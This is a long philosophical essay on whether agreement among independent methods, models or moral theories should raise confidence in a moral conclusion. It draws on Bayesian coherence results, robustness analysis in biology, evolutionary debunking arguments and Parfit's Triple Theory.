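A good source here is one that is a tenth as likely to report a claim if it is false as it is if the claim is true. For a poor source, the fraction is a half. To find the probability that all three claims are true after the reports, we multiply each possibility by this fraction once for every false claim it contains, and then compare the first possibility with the total. For the first set and good sources, that is

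0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.61.

Good sources seldom make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. This is more likely in the first set, so the second deserves more confidence. With poor sources, the second set's high chance of two false claims also becomes a serious danger, and the first set deserves more confidence. But the coherence of the sets does not depend on the sources. A measure that ranks the first set as more coherent is therefore a bad guide to confidence when the sources are good, and one that ranks the second as more coherent is a bad guide when they are poor.

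Olsson obtained a similar result for the simplest case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. In this model each witness is either completely reliable or makes the claim at random, with a probability equal to the claim's starting probability, and we don't know which. Let *h* be the starting probability of the claim and *t* the probability that a given witness is the reliable kind. After both have made the claim, its probability is

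(*h* + *t*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *t*²(1 − *h*)).

If *t* is 0.5, agreement raises the probability of a claim that started at 0.5 to 0.90, and that of a claim that started at 0.1 to 0.93. If *t* is only 0.1, the first claim ends at 0.60 and the second at 0.33. An improbable claim has further to rise, but random witnesses would also be less likely to agree on it, and which effect is larger depends on *t*. If the claim is improbable enough, the second effect is larger even when *t* is 0.1, and a claim that started at one in a thousand ends at 0.93, much as Lewis expected.

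Shogenji's measure gives a higher coherence score to agreement on the less probable claim, so it goes wrong when *t* is 0.1. A measure that did the reverse would go wrong when *t* is 0.5. Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes between cases of full agreement goes wrong for some value of *t*. The overlap measure gives every case of full agreement a score of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but Ruth can't learn anything from that score about how probable the claim is.

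There are several ways to resist these results. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that some pairs of sets can't be ranked by coherence. Olsson points out that a measure could also avoid their example by giving the two sets the same score. Schupbach (2007) argues in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* that they chose the wrong things to hold equal, and that other plausible choices avoid the result. Bovens and Hartmann hold both reliability and the starting probability of the whole set fixed, while Olsson holds only reliability fixed. This reply looks promising, but if its defenders hold enough things fixed, they risk making the link between coherence and truth hold by definition.

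The impossibility results do not refute the agreement heuristic, which requires only that the reports raise the probability of what they support. They did so in all the examples above, sometimes by a great deal. But Ruth cannot infer that one moral outlook is more likely to be true than another just because the conclusions behind it fit together better. She would also need to know how reliable her methods are.

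### Coherence as a rule of thumb

Angere argues in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* that coherence can indicate how probable a set of claims is without being an infallible guide. The later *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008) introduces a *degree* of truth-conduciveness, which measures how useful coherence is as a rule of thumb for someone who knows only part of what she would need to calculate the probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angere used computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases.

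Angere found that all the coherence measures he compared are about equally good when a person knows very little, and that they differ in quality only as she learns more. One of them is the probability that all the claims are true before anyone reports them. This is hardly a measure of coherence, since it gives two witnesses who both accuse Steve the same score as two whose lists of suspects overlap only on Steve. So if Ruth has nothing else to go on, she may reasonably prefer the more coherent of two sets of conclusions, but she would gain little from a sophisticated measure.

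Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, instead tested how well coherence separates sets that contain only true claims from sets that contain at least one falsehood. They generated random collections of possible worlds, gave each world a random probability, and picked one as the actual world. They then generated random sets of two to seven claims, scored each set on four measures of coherence, and checked whether all its claims were true in the actual world. All four measures did better than guessing but fell well short of perfect. For larger sets, two measures were clearly better than the others. One of these, which was new, compares how much the claims overlap with how much they would overlap if they were independent of each other.

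These findings are encouraging for people who rely on coherence, but "most cases" means most of the cases that a program generates, and nobody knows whether moral questions resemble them. Hartmann and Trpin also paired every claim with a true piece of evidence that made it more probable, because fairy tales can be perfectly coherent and still have nothing to do with reality. For example, the claim that Mary has a lamb might be paired with the true evidence that she lives on a farm, even if she keeps some other animal. Brandt's complaint about coherent fictions was that moral convictions may have no such evidence behind them. If Ruth could show that each of her convictions had such evidence, she would already have much of what she hoped to get from coherence.

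### What the numbers take for granted in ethics

The calculations so far work only if the question has a correct answer, because *r* is the probability of giving that answer. The answer could be a moral truth or come from Ruth's idealized values, but if there is neither kind of answer, *r* is undefined.

Ruth also needs some reason to think that *r* is better than chance. She could test her methods on moral questions she thinks she can already answer, such as whether slavery is wrong, much as we can check a thermometer in boiling water. But the method of adjusting principles to cases starts from judgments like that one, so it would pass almost automatically. Slavery was also not always an easy question. Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, defended it. A method that does well on questions Ruth finds obvious may do much worse on the others, which are the ones for which she wants a second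 method.

Agreement may still justify a small increase in her confidence. If Knight is right that a considered judgment is at least weak evidence, each of her methods might have a reliability of about 0.55 on a yes-or-no question. Three independent yeses would then raise her confidence from 0.5 to 0.65.

A single figure for reliability can also hide a bias towards one answer. Imagining a mother who waits for a test result might lead Ruth to yes 95% of the time if yes is correct, and 85% of the time if it is not. If the two answers are equally likely to be correct, the method is right 55% of the time. But a yes should raise her confidence in yes only from 0.50 to 0.53, while a no should lower it to 0.25.

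Usually she won't know *r*. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all her methods have a reliability of 0.7 and that they all have a reliability of 0.4. Three independent yeses then bring her to about 0.63, compared with 0.93 if she knew *r* was 0.7. If the worse possibility is 0.3 instead of 0.4, she should still be at 0.5 even if a hundred methods agree, because a hundred yeses are as likely from good methods when yes is correct as from bad methods when it is not.

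## When two methods count as independent

Three yeses raised Ruth's confidence to 0.93 when her methods were independent, but only to 0.76 when there was an even chance that they all repeated one influence. To judge which figure is more accurate, she has to know what her methods have in common. Scientists have a similar problem when several imperfect models or instruments give the same result, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such agreement should increase confidence in the result.

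### Truth from flawed models

Levins (1966) pointed out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of a wild population might need a hundred simultaneous equations, which nobody could solve. Biologists therefore simplify, and then can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed attacking the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and described "our truth" as "the intersection of independent lies." If the models lead to similar results, the results probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

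Levins's example of a result that passes is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. One of his models allows only two distinct habitats, another allows a continuous range, and a third adds simple genetics. All three support the conclusion. His example of a result that fails is that populations with a higher natural growth rate are smaller on average. Two quite different sets of equations imply it, but he traced both results to the same unintended effect. In both sets, increasing the number used for the growth rate also made overcrowded populations crash faster.

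Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to instruments, experiments and the senses, and explained its appeal with arithmetic. If each step in a five-step argument has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, the argument fails 41% of the time. If five independent arguments for the same conclusion each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is only one in 100,000.

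The argument from agreement depends on the methods being independent, and Wimsatt warned that scientists often assume independence when they don't have it. His main example is group selection, in which some groups outlast or outbreed others because of their members' traits. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, almost all of which implied that it rarely matters. But in his laboratory experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so they are unlikely to have biased the models against it on purpose. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of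 thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals.

### What agreement between false models can support

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out the argument that the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober made against the whole approach in 1993. If we know at least one of our models is true, then anything they all imply is true. If we know they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, we learn nothing from their agreement. But biologists turn to this method because every model they have is false. Orzack and Sober also noticed that Levins wanted his models to share a basic biological assumption, which means the models can't be independent.

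The first part of the objection seems too strong. A model that is false in some respects can still be right about a particular question more often than not, just as an imperfect witness can. But Orzack and Sober are right that agreement can't guarantee truth, and that we need some reason to trust the models besides their agreement.

Levins replied that observation supplies this reason, because biologists use observation to choose the assumption their models share and to test what follows from it. Weisberg develops the reply with a result about pesticides. In the simplest model of predators and prey, a pesticide that kills both leaves more prey relative to predators. The same thing happens if we limit the number of prey, or how much each predator can eat. In all these models, the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, while the death rate of the predators mostly controls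 the number of prey. Their agreement therefore supports the conditional claim that, other things being equal, if a real population works like that, a pesticide will have this effect. Biologists have to find out whether a given population does work like that by observing it in the field.

The agreement between Ruth's three methods also supports a conditional claim. If the judgments behind all three are sound, strangers abroad count as much as her neighbours. This is worth knowing because it means her answer doesn't depend on the details of the pond case or on how well the councillor argued that day. But she can't check the judgments themselves by observation.

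### Ruling out a rival explanation

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach thinks that philosophers have been wrong to look for independence at all. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown wondered whether the grains' unusual shape was responsible, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so he tried ground-up minerals, which also moved. Later experimenters changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, physicists had concluded that invisible movements in the liquid were pushing the particles around.

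These experiments were nearly identical, and they were not independent in the sense that Ruth's calculations require. If a vital force had been causing the motion, seeing one kind of pollen move would have made it much more likely that the next kind would move too. Yet together the experiments made a strong case. Schupbach argues that this is because each new experiment could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. On his account, a new method adds evidence when its result is very likely if the explanation we favour is true, but very unlikely if a rival explanation of our earlier results is true.

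Suppose that, after working through her cases, Ruth gives a probability of 0.5 to the explanation that the correct answer is yes and that her reasoning was sensitive to this. She gives 0.3 to the rival explanation that vivid examples like the drowning child carried her along, and 0.2 to everything else, such as her upbringing. She now tries a method that uses no vivid examples. A yes is almost certain if her reasoning was sound, and almost impossible if the examples had done all the work. Suppose it is also almost certain on the remaining explanations. If she gets a yes, the probability that her reasoning was sound becomes

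0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71.

If she had at first given the vivid examples only 0.05 and the remaining explanations 0.45, the same yes would have raised her probability only to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Schupbach proves that, in general, a method helps more if the explanation it eliminates was plausible and fitted the earlier results well. A method that would give yes under every explanation leaves her at 0.5, however different it looks from the one she used before.

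### Ruth's methods under Schupbach's test

Ruth got her first yes from two examples, the child in the pond and the family who moved into the next street. Something peculiar to these examples may have produced that yes, since Singer designed the pond example to persuade people of his view. Her reading about malaria used neither example, so if that explanation were right, she might well have reached a no. Her second yes therefore counts against that explanation.

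But Ruth may just pity anyone she pictures clearly enough. In that case, we would expect her to answer yes for both the pond and the malaria ward, so her evenings of imagining did nothing to rule pity out. She could have given herself a chance of answering no by spending as many evenings imagining an old man in her own street who can't afford to heat his house.

The debate with her critics is a better test of whether she is relying only on pity. Pity is little help in answering the theorist's argument about shared institutions or the councillor's worry about spreading concern too thinly, so if she had nothing else to offer, she should have run out of answers. But she also judged whether her answers were good enough, after already reaching the same conclusion by two other methods. Perhaps she has been defending her original conclusion all along, which would explain why the second and third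 methods agreed with the first. To rule that out, somebody would have to use one of the later methods without knowing the results of the earlier ones.

### What the methods share

Loyalty to an earlier answer is only one of the things that could have led all three methods to the same mistake.

| What the methods share | How it could produce three mistaken yeses | What change would expose it |
|---|---|---|
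| Initial judgments | Ruth assumes throughout that giving is for relieving suffering, so loyalty and gratitude barely count | Start from her judgments about promises, gratitude and loyalty, and leave suffering out |
| The same brain | She responds to one face more strongly than to any number of people she can't picture | Replace the faces with written figures, or ask people who are less easily moved |
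| Culture and language | "Impartial" sounds like praise to her, and "parochial" like an insult | Put the question without either word, to people who grew up thinking it shameful to neglect their own |
| Advisers | The friend who lent her the books also introduced her to both critics | Let someone who expects a no choose the books and the critics |
| The sense of when to stop | She feels finished when she reaches a yes, and restless when she reaches a no | Set the stopping point in advance, and keep going for as long after a yes as after a no |

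Under each of the three stopping rules, Ruth has to decide for herself that the condition holds. If she finds a yes more comfortable, she may decide this sooner when her current answer is yes. The last row is easy to overlook because the rules sound so different.

Ruth's critics may share some of her mistakes, even though their disagreement with her makes them look like the most independent part of her evidence. Wade's modellers disagreed about group selection and still made the same mistakes. Both of Ruth's critics live in a town where people would think it ugly to say outright that foreigners matter less, so they may have given her only the politest versions of their arguments. A blunter opponent might have been harder to answer.

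A different answer would show that Ruth's yes depends on something she changed, but not which answer is mistaken. Biologists once saw bag-shaped structures in bacteria under the electron microscope, but concluded that sample preparation had created them after finding that they appeared only with certain methods. Ruth knows far less about what distorts moral judgment. If her yes disappears when she starts from loyalty instead of suffering, perhaps she had been overlooking loyalty, or perhaps only suffering matters and she has now left it out.

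These changes also leave some shared influences in place. Asking a calmer person can expose a mistake that comes from Ruth's temperament, but not one that comes from being human.

### Evolution as a common cause

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection is an influence of that kind. Our ancestors left more descendants if they cared for their children and returned favours, whether or not those attitudes were correct. If moral realism is true and evolution had no connection with the moral truths, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our judgments matched them. A realist could say that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped these truths, but it is simpler to say that it favoured those whose attitudes helped them survive and have children. Street concludes that we should give up realism.

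We can also read her argument as a claim about a common cause. If natural selection shaped the judgments that everyone starts from, people could agree across every method and culture only because they share ancestors. In Schupbach's terms, this is a rival explanation that no human method could rule out.

Ruth's yes is an awkward case for it, though. Hayward (2017) remarks in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection* that a taste for global justice would have been a disadvantage to our ancestors, while favouring relatives would have helped them. An evolved bias should therefore have pushed Ruth towards no, which is where she began. But Hayward also describes two ways evolution might still lie behind her yes. One trait can bring another with it, as a polar bear's warm coat is also heavy, and concern for distant strangers may have come along with the dispositions that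 let small communities live together. Or culture may have extended those dispositions to the whole world. Neither process has any obvious tendency to produce true beliefs.

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon replied to Street that evolution isn't the only influence on what we think. We can also correct our judgments by reasoning about them, as Ruth did when she gave up the principle that distance matters. Street had anticipated this reply. When we reflect, she says, we use some of our judgments to assess others. The conviction that made Ruth give up her principle has the same evolutionary origin as the principle itself. So if evolution has contaminated all our judgments, it has contaminated the ones we use to correct the rest.

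Hayward thinks this rejoinder works only if most of our starting judgments are false, and that Street can't show that they are without casting doubt on our eyesight too. We trust our eyes because we assume the world is roughly as it looks, and evolution then explains why we see it well. We might also assume that morality has something to do with care and cooperation, in which case evolution explains how we came to have some true moral beliefs. Evolution also gave us some false ones, so Hayward concludes that we start with a mixture. Hayward still doubts that reflection can separate the true beliefs from the false ones, because reflection favours views that are coherent and free of conflict, and truths that hold independently of us may not be so tidy.

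The difference between "mostly false" and "mixed" matters to the agreement heuristic. If most of Ruth's starting judgments are false, her methods may do worse than chance, and their agreement could count against her answer. If her judgments are mixed, the value of agreement depends on which methods rely on the false ones. Suppose that a fifth of her judgments are false but each method relies on different false ones. The methods should then sometimes disagree, so their agreement is some evidence for her answer. But if all three methods rely on the same false judgment, they can agree on a wrong answer even though the other four fifths of her judgments are true.

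### Counting only the methods that agree

Agreement can mislead even when methods share nothing, if Ruth chooses which results to mention. Suppose she tried eight methods and tells her brother only about three that gave a yes. If all eight amount to coin tosses, she will still get at least three yeses about 86% of the time.

The problem remains even if all eight methods are independent and have a reliability of 0.7. She would then get at least three yeses 99% of the time when yes is correct, and 45% of the time when it isn't. If her brother starts with a probability of 0.5 that yes is correct, and knows that she would report three yeses whenever she could, he should rise only to about 0.69, slightly less than after one yes from a single method she had chosen in advance. If he then learns that the other five methods all gave no, he should drop to about 0.16.

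Ruth can mislead herself in the same way without hiding anything. Perhaps she gets a no from her reading, remembers that she had a cold that week, and tries again, though she wouldn't have thought of the cold if the answer had been yes. Three methods that are no better than coin flips will all give yes one time in eight. If she retries each no once, the chance rises to 42%.

Trying many methods is fine, and so is even stopping as soon as three support a claim, provided the person counts every result she got along the way.

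### Precision and accuracy

The same distinction comes up in any measurement. Teller's *Measurement Accuracy Realism* explains it with the standard comparison to arrows shot at a target. The arrows are *accurate* if they land near the bullseye and *precise* if they land near each other, so a tight cluster at the edge of the target is precise but inaccurate.

Suppose that a neighbour counts for 100, and the correct figure for a stranger abroad is 78. Ruth's three methods give 97, 98 and 99, while her brother's give 60, 75 and 90. Her answers agree far better than his, but her average is wrong by 20 and his by only 3. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts, the square of this gap and the spread of the answers around their own average:

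Ruth: 20² + 0.7 ≈ 401
Her brother: 3² + 150 = 159

Ruth can find the 0.7 by comparing her methods with each other. To find the 20, she would need to know where the target is, and unlike an archer, she can't walk up and look. Adding more methods with the same bias won't reduce the 20.

Teller doubts that even a phrase like "the temperature of the water in this glass" picks out one exact number, because the world is too complicated for our words to refer to anything so definite. "How much strangers count" is surely no more definite, so there may be no exact value of 78 for Ruth to find. But her answers could still be far off, because even an inexact value falls within a rough range.

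### Tests Ruth could run

Ruth can't see the correct answer, but she can try to make her methods disagree. Before using any of them, she should write down which methods she will use, where each will stop, and what would count as a yes or a no. She should then give the list to a friend, who will notice if she drops one of the methods without saying so. If she thinks of a better method halfway through, she can add it and note what her results were at that point.

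To vary her starting judgments, she could divide them at random into two groups and look for principles that fit each group on its own. If both groups lead to yes, no single judgment is responsible. If only the group with the pond case does, her answer may rest on that case, and she should look harder at it. This test can't detect a bias that affects both groups.

Ruth can't reverse the order of the arguments for herself, but she could ask friends who haven't thought about the question to listen to both critics, and toss a coin to decide whom each friend hears first. Two friends would not be enough, since they might disagree regardless of the order. With a dozen or so in each group, a large difference between the groups' answers would suggest that Ruth said yes partly because the theorist spoke first.

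Finally, she should give the question to someone with the opposite sympathies, perhaps a man who has run the town's food bank for twenty years. He should use the same methods without knowing her answer, and she has to choose him before she knows his. If he says yes, it will be much harder to attribute her own yes to a soft spot for people far away, or to loyalty to something she had said before. If he says no, she has to count that too, even if she can think of reasons why a man who runs a food bank would say it.

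## Agreement between moral theories

The man from the food bank would show Ruth whether her answer depends on her own sympathies. Philosophers also look for agreement between moral theories that generations of scholars have built from different starting points. Derek Parfit made the most ambitious attempt to show such agreement in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles, and he compared their followers to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Kantians and consequentialists have spent about two centuries looking for each other's mistakes, so their agreement seems much better evidence than Ruth answering yes three times.

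### How Parfit revised the theories

One of the best-known forms of Kantian ethics forbids a person to act on a policy that she could not rationally will everyone to follow. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism forbids an act if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Consequentialism assesses acts or rules by how good their outcomes are. Parfit changed each theory to deal with objections, and was not trying to stay faithful to Kant or Scanlon.

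| Theory | Problem | Parfit's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | A man who treats women as inferior could will that every man do so, because he will never be on the receiving end | Ask which principles *everyone* could rationally will |
| Contractualism | Scanlon let people object to a principle only on their own behalf, so the losses of many could not add up against the loss of one | Let people appeal to impartial reasons too, including how many others a principle would help |
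| Consequentialism | If we judge each act by its outcome, the surgeon may kill one patient to save five | Judge principles by how things would go if everyone accepted them |

The last revision helps with the surgeon case because people would be afraid to go into hospital if they knew that doctors might kill them for their organs.

Parfit also changed what it means to will something rationally. On his account, a person can rationally will something if she has sufficient reason to, and her reasons do not depend on what she happens to want. Scanlon objected that this reverses Kant's order, since Kant began with rationality and worked towards reasons.

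### How the theories join up

Parfit connects Kantian ethics to rule consequentialism with an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. We ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
2. A person can rationally will whatever she has sufficient reason to will.
3. Some set of principles would make things go best if everyone accepted it.
4. Everyone has stronger impartial reasons to choose that set than to choose any other.
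5. Nobody's other reasons, such as concern for her own life, decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
6. For any set that is significantly worse, somebody lacks sufficient reason to choose it.
7. So the best set is the only one that everyone could rationally will, and we ought to follow it.

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one woman on a rock or five people on another rock before the tide covers both, and the woman is closer. The six have to choose between two principles: saving the greater number or saving whoever is closest. On Parfit's view, the woman could rationally choose either, because the first saves more people and the second saves her. But the five have no good reason to choose the second, since it is worse for them and worse overall. So all six could agree only on saving the greater number.

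The argument depends most on step 5. Anyone who thinks the woman would be irrational to choose her own death will reject that step, and the argument then fails. *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion*, an essay on Parfit's view of moral progress, concludes that his case for agreement depends on his concept of reasons, which he grounds in objective values, and won't persuade people who don't share that concept.

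The argument connecting this to contractualism is shorter. Suppose someone objects to a principle in the best set. According to step 6, for every significantly worse alternative, somebody would lack sufficient reason to accept it. There is therefore a stronger objection to the alternative, and it would be unreasonable to reject the original principle. Parfit claimed only that this connection very probably holds. The case of the woman on the rock gives some reason to doubt it. Even if she could rationally accept the principle that lets her drown, she could also rationally refuse it, and it isn't obvious that refusing would be unreasonable.

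Parfit combines the results in his Triple Theory. According to this theory, an act is wrong if and only if it breaks a principle that meets three conditions: making it a universal law would make things go best, it is one of the only principles everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and nobody could reasonably reject it.

Many philosophers deny that the traditions themselves have agreed. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) reports that members of all three have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view and gets agreement only because he is biased towards one of the others.

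### If only some people accept the principles

The philosopher Michael Ridge objects to the consequentialist part of the argument. He thinks Parfit misunderstood how a plausible rule consequentialism should deal with variation in how many people follow a moral code.

The best principle for giving to charity depends on how many people accept it. Suppose that everyone earns the same and that ending severe poverty would take 2% of everyone's income. If everyone accepts a principle of giving 2%, the need is met, and a principle of giving 10% would make people poorer for no purpose. But if only one person in five accepts the principle, giving 2% leaves four fifths of the need unmet, while giving 10% covers all of it (a fifth of 10% is 2%). A more complicated principle could require people to give more when others give less, but they would have to know how much everyone else was giving, and some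 might resent paying for those who gave nothing.

Ridge prefers what he calls variable-rate rule-utilitarianism, which ranks codes by the average amount of good they would do across all levels of acceptance, from nobody to everybody. The top-ranked code might not be the best one when everyone accepts it. Parfit's Kantian formula selects a code that everyone could will everyone to accept, so the two theories may select different codes.

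Ridge concludes that Parfit's argument is unsound, but asks whether his own theory could support the image of a single mountain for other reasons. He has a good reason to change rule consequentialism, since moral codes seldom have everyone's support. But if a small repair to one theory can break the agreement, then the agreement depended on a detail that had little to do with the dispute between Kantians and consequentialists.

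### From agreement to truth

Parfit hoped that agreement between theories would help to defend moral realism. He was troubled by disagreement among people who have the same evidence, have judged equally well in the past and are equally likely to be misled. He thought we cannot rationally keep a belief if we have no reason to think it more likely to be true than the conflicting belief of such a person. He also thought that if there are no moral truths, nothing matters. According to Baumann, the aim was to put ethics in no worse a position than many other subjects, where people disagree at first but the best theories agree.

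If lasting disagreement between good theories counts against moral realism, agreement should count at least slightly in its favour, provided the agreement wasn't inevitable. But if Parfit's argument is valid and its premises about reasons are true, his Kantian theory implies his rule consequentialism whether or not either theory is true. Their agreement is then closer to one piece of evidence stated twice than to two independent pieces of evidence.

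Someone who learns that two theories are equivalent has reason to be equally confident in both, but the equivalence does not determine how confident she should be. Suppose Ruth gives Parfit's Kantian principle a probability of 0.6 and his rule consequentialism 0.2, and then learns that they are equivalent. She might raise the lower figure, but she might equally lower the higher one if she thinks she overlooked something unattractive in the Kantian principle.

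The agreement also depends partly on which theories Parfit selected. He criticized act consequentialism, which judges acts one at a time, and left it out of the Triple Theory. He had reasons to do so, such as the surgeon case, but many philosophers accept act consequentialism despite that case. Anyone who counts the theories that agree should also count this one as disagreeing.

### The same verdicts for incompatible reasons

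Even if all these objections fail and the three theories do agree about which acts are wrong, they still seem to disagree about why. A consequentialist thinks that breaking a promise is usually wrong because of the consequences of a principle that allows it, while a Kantian thinks it is wrong because not everyone could will such a principle. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List pointed out in 2017 that this resembles the problem of *underdetermination* in science, in which the same data fit two or more incompatible theories.

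Newton's physics provides a scientific example. Newton believed in absolute space and supposed that the centre of the solar system was at rest in it. Someone could accept all of Newton's laws but claim that the whole solar system is drifting through absolute space at a constant ten kilometres a second. The two claims cannot both be true, but they imply the same eclipses, tides and orbits, because in Newton's physics a steady motion that everything shares has no observable effect.

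In the moral case, our verdicts about acts serve as the data. Philosophers known as consequentializers claim that for any plausible non-consequentialist theory, they can build a consequentialist one with exactly the same verdicts. Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, describes how they identify what the original theory requires, treat those requirements as judgments about the value of outcomes, and weigh the outcomes until the verdicts match.

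A Kantian theory might forbid the surgeon to kill his patient to save five others, even if the five would otherwise be murdered. A consequentializer could match this verdict by giving −100 to a killing by the person who is acting and −1 to every other death. The surgeon then scores −100 if he kills the patient and −5 if he does not, so he must not kill, whatever threatens the five. If the Kantian theory also forbids killing one person to save a thousand, the consequentializer can lower the −100 to below −1,000. The two theories give the same verdicts, but one appeals to the value of the outcome and the other might appeal to the wrong of using the patient merely as a means. Other philosophers do the reverse, building theories that match consequentialist verdicts without appealing to outcomes. *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics* compares both projects to the algorithms that some philosophers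 of science use to produce rivals to any scientific theory.

Baumann turns underdetermination into a sceptical argument with three premises. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts. Some of these rivals are equally believable. And when two rival theories are equally believable, we should not believe either. So we should not believe even our best moral theories.

The second premise is the easiest to resist. The −100 looks contrived, since nobody would choose it except to copy an existing theory, and this seems a reason to prefer the original. Parfit's three theories seem less contrived, because each comes from a tradition with its own reasons for its claims. But if one of them is simpler or explains more, we should prefer it, and it is no longer clear what the others add.

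Even if the argument succeeds, it need not make us doubt the verdicts. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 0.3 to each of the three theories and 0.1 to the possibility that all three are false. She should not believe any of them. But if all three imply that she must save the drowning child, she should be at least 90% confident that she must, since the verdict is correct whichever of them is true. This reasoning adds the theories' probabilities rather than treating each theory as independent evidence for the verdict, so a fourth theory to which she gives 0.05 could add no more than 0.05 to her confidence.

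The figure of 0.9 assumes that Ruth gives these probabilities to the versions that agree. Ridge says that any reasonable person would put the Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist traditions on a short list of the most promising moral theories. But if the critics are right that Parfit's versions belong to their traditions only in name, Ruth can't transfer her confidence in the traditions to them. If she gives each of Parfit's versions only 0.1, their agreement guarantees the verdict a probability of only 0.3, and any probability above that depends on what other theories imply.

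Baumann would still ask why we should trust the verdicts if we can't tell which explanation of them is correct. Newton's case suggests an answer, because nobody needed to know how fast the solar system was drifting to predict an eclipse. But astronomers could check their prediction by watching the eclipse. As Baumann notes, realists and anti-realists about science generally agree that we can know about what we observe, whereas moral anti-realists doubt the verdicts as well as the theories. Ruth's 0.9 reflects how much she trusts the theories, and if she trusts them only because they fit her verdicts, her reasoning is circular.

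### One theory instead of three

Parfit could avoid underdetermination by treating the Triple Theory as a single theory that replaces the other three. He sometimes writes this way, as when he describes one higher-level wrong-making property that includes all the others. But Baumann argues that this leaves him in a dilemma, because three theories would support the same verdicts with incompatible explanations, while a single theory would not reconcile the traditions.

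Parfit admits that the Triple Theory is consequentialist about which principles we should follow but not about why we should follow them, and he calls it only one-third consequentialist. Baumann thinks it isn't consequentialist at all, because consequentialists are united by explaining right and wrong in terms of outcomes. If a Kantian and a consequentialist agree that a certain lie is wrong, neither becomes partly a follower of the other's theory. A consequentialist who accepts the Triple Theory therefore has to give up the claim that made her a consequentialist. And if the theory's explanation is Kantian, contractualists are also mistaken about the fundamental question of why acts are right or wrong.

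Perhaps an act can instead be wrong for three reasons, each of them part of the full explanation. Every tradition would then be partly right. But Kantians and their opponents do not usually think of their own explanations as only part of the truth. It is also unclear how three explanations at the same level could combine into one if each picks out the same principles.

Merging the theories has a similar effect on the evidence, because a joint statement signed by three people is only one statement. The history of how each tradition reached its principles may still provide separate support. But if consequentialists reached the right principles through a mistaken explanation, either they were lucky or something other than that explanation led them there. For example, philosophers in all three traditions may have been trying to fit the same judgments about cases.

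### Theories that fit the same judgments

Philosophers usually attack a moral theory by finding a case where it gives a verdict few people can accept. Its defenders then often amend it. *Looking Back and Ahead*, the closing chapter of Baumann's book on moral underdetermination, suggests that decades of such disputes have brought the verdicts of rival traditions into agreement. Consequentialists, for example, have changed their theory of value many times since John Stuart Mill, often to answer objections.

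If so, agreement on the cases that philosophers used as objections is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct. Suppose philosophers amend three theories until each one forbids the surgeon to kill. Ruth can't then cite them as further support for her judgment about the surgeon, because philosophers would have kept amending any theory that permitted the killing. Much the same happens when one person seeks reflective equilibrium, except that here rival schools make the adjustments over several generations.

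The theories could provide new evidence about cases that nobody used to build them. A scientist who fits a curve to twenty measurements learns little if it passes near those twenty, but more if it also passes near the next ten. Suppose we found ten new yes-or-no cases and worked out what each of the three theories implies. If their verdicts were coin tosses, all three would agree on any one case a quarter of the time, and on all ten about once in a million tries, so agreement on all ten would need an explanation.

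That explanation might still be a shared mistake. Three theories fitted to the moral judgments of Aristotle's Athens would probably have agreed, in new cases, that slavery was acceptable. Agreement on new cases can show that the theories have picked up a real pattern in our judgments, but not that the pattern is a moral truth. It would be stronger evidence if all three theories opposed a common judgment for different reasons and people later rejected that judgment after learning more, especially if the theories hadn't influenced them.

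Questions about future people may be a better source of new cases than hospitals and lifeboats. Uppsala University's research project *Hidden Convergence in Ethics* investigates whether the most advanced versions of the rival traditions are becoming more similar at a deeper level. It aims to develop criteria for how similar two theories are, and to apply them to changes philosophers have made in response to problems about future generations and coordination. These problems are hard for every tradition. If philosophers in each tradition reached the same answer, this would be more informative than another agreement about the surgeon, unless they had borrowed the answer from one another.

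### Why agreement between theories should reassure anyone

Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026) address this question most directly in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*. They consider five views instead of Parfit's three: consequentialism about welfare, Kantianism, contractualism, virtue ethics and common-sense morality. These views appear to give the same practical advice in many situations, and it is natural to think this should make us more confident in it. Kappel and colleagues ask what could justify the extra confidence, a question they say other philosophers have rarely addressed.

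Kappel and colleagues distinguish several kinds and structures of convergence and propose a way of thinking about its value as evidence. Their main conclusion is that even if we grant the non-sceptical assumptions common in moral epistemology, it is harder to explain why convergence matters than most people would think. They do not go as far as saying that convergence is worthless. But granting those assumptions makes the problem more serious for defenders of agreement, who can't solve it just by dismissing moral scepticism.

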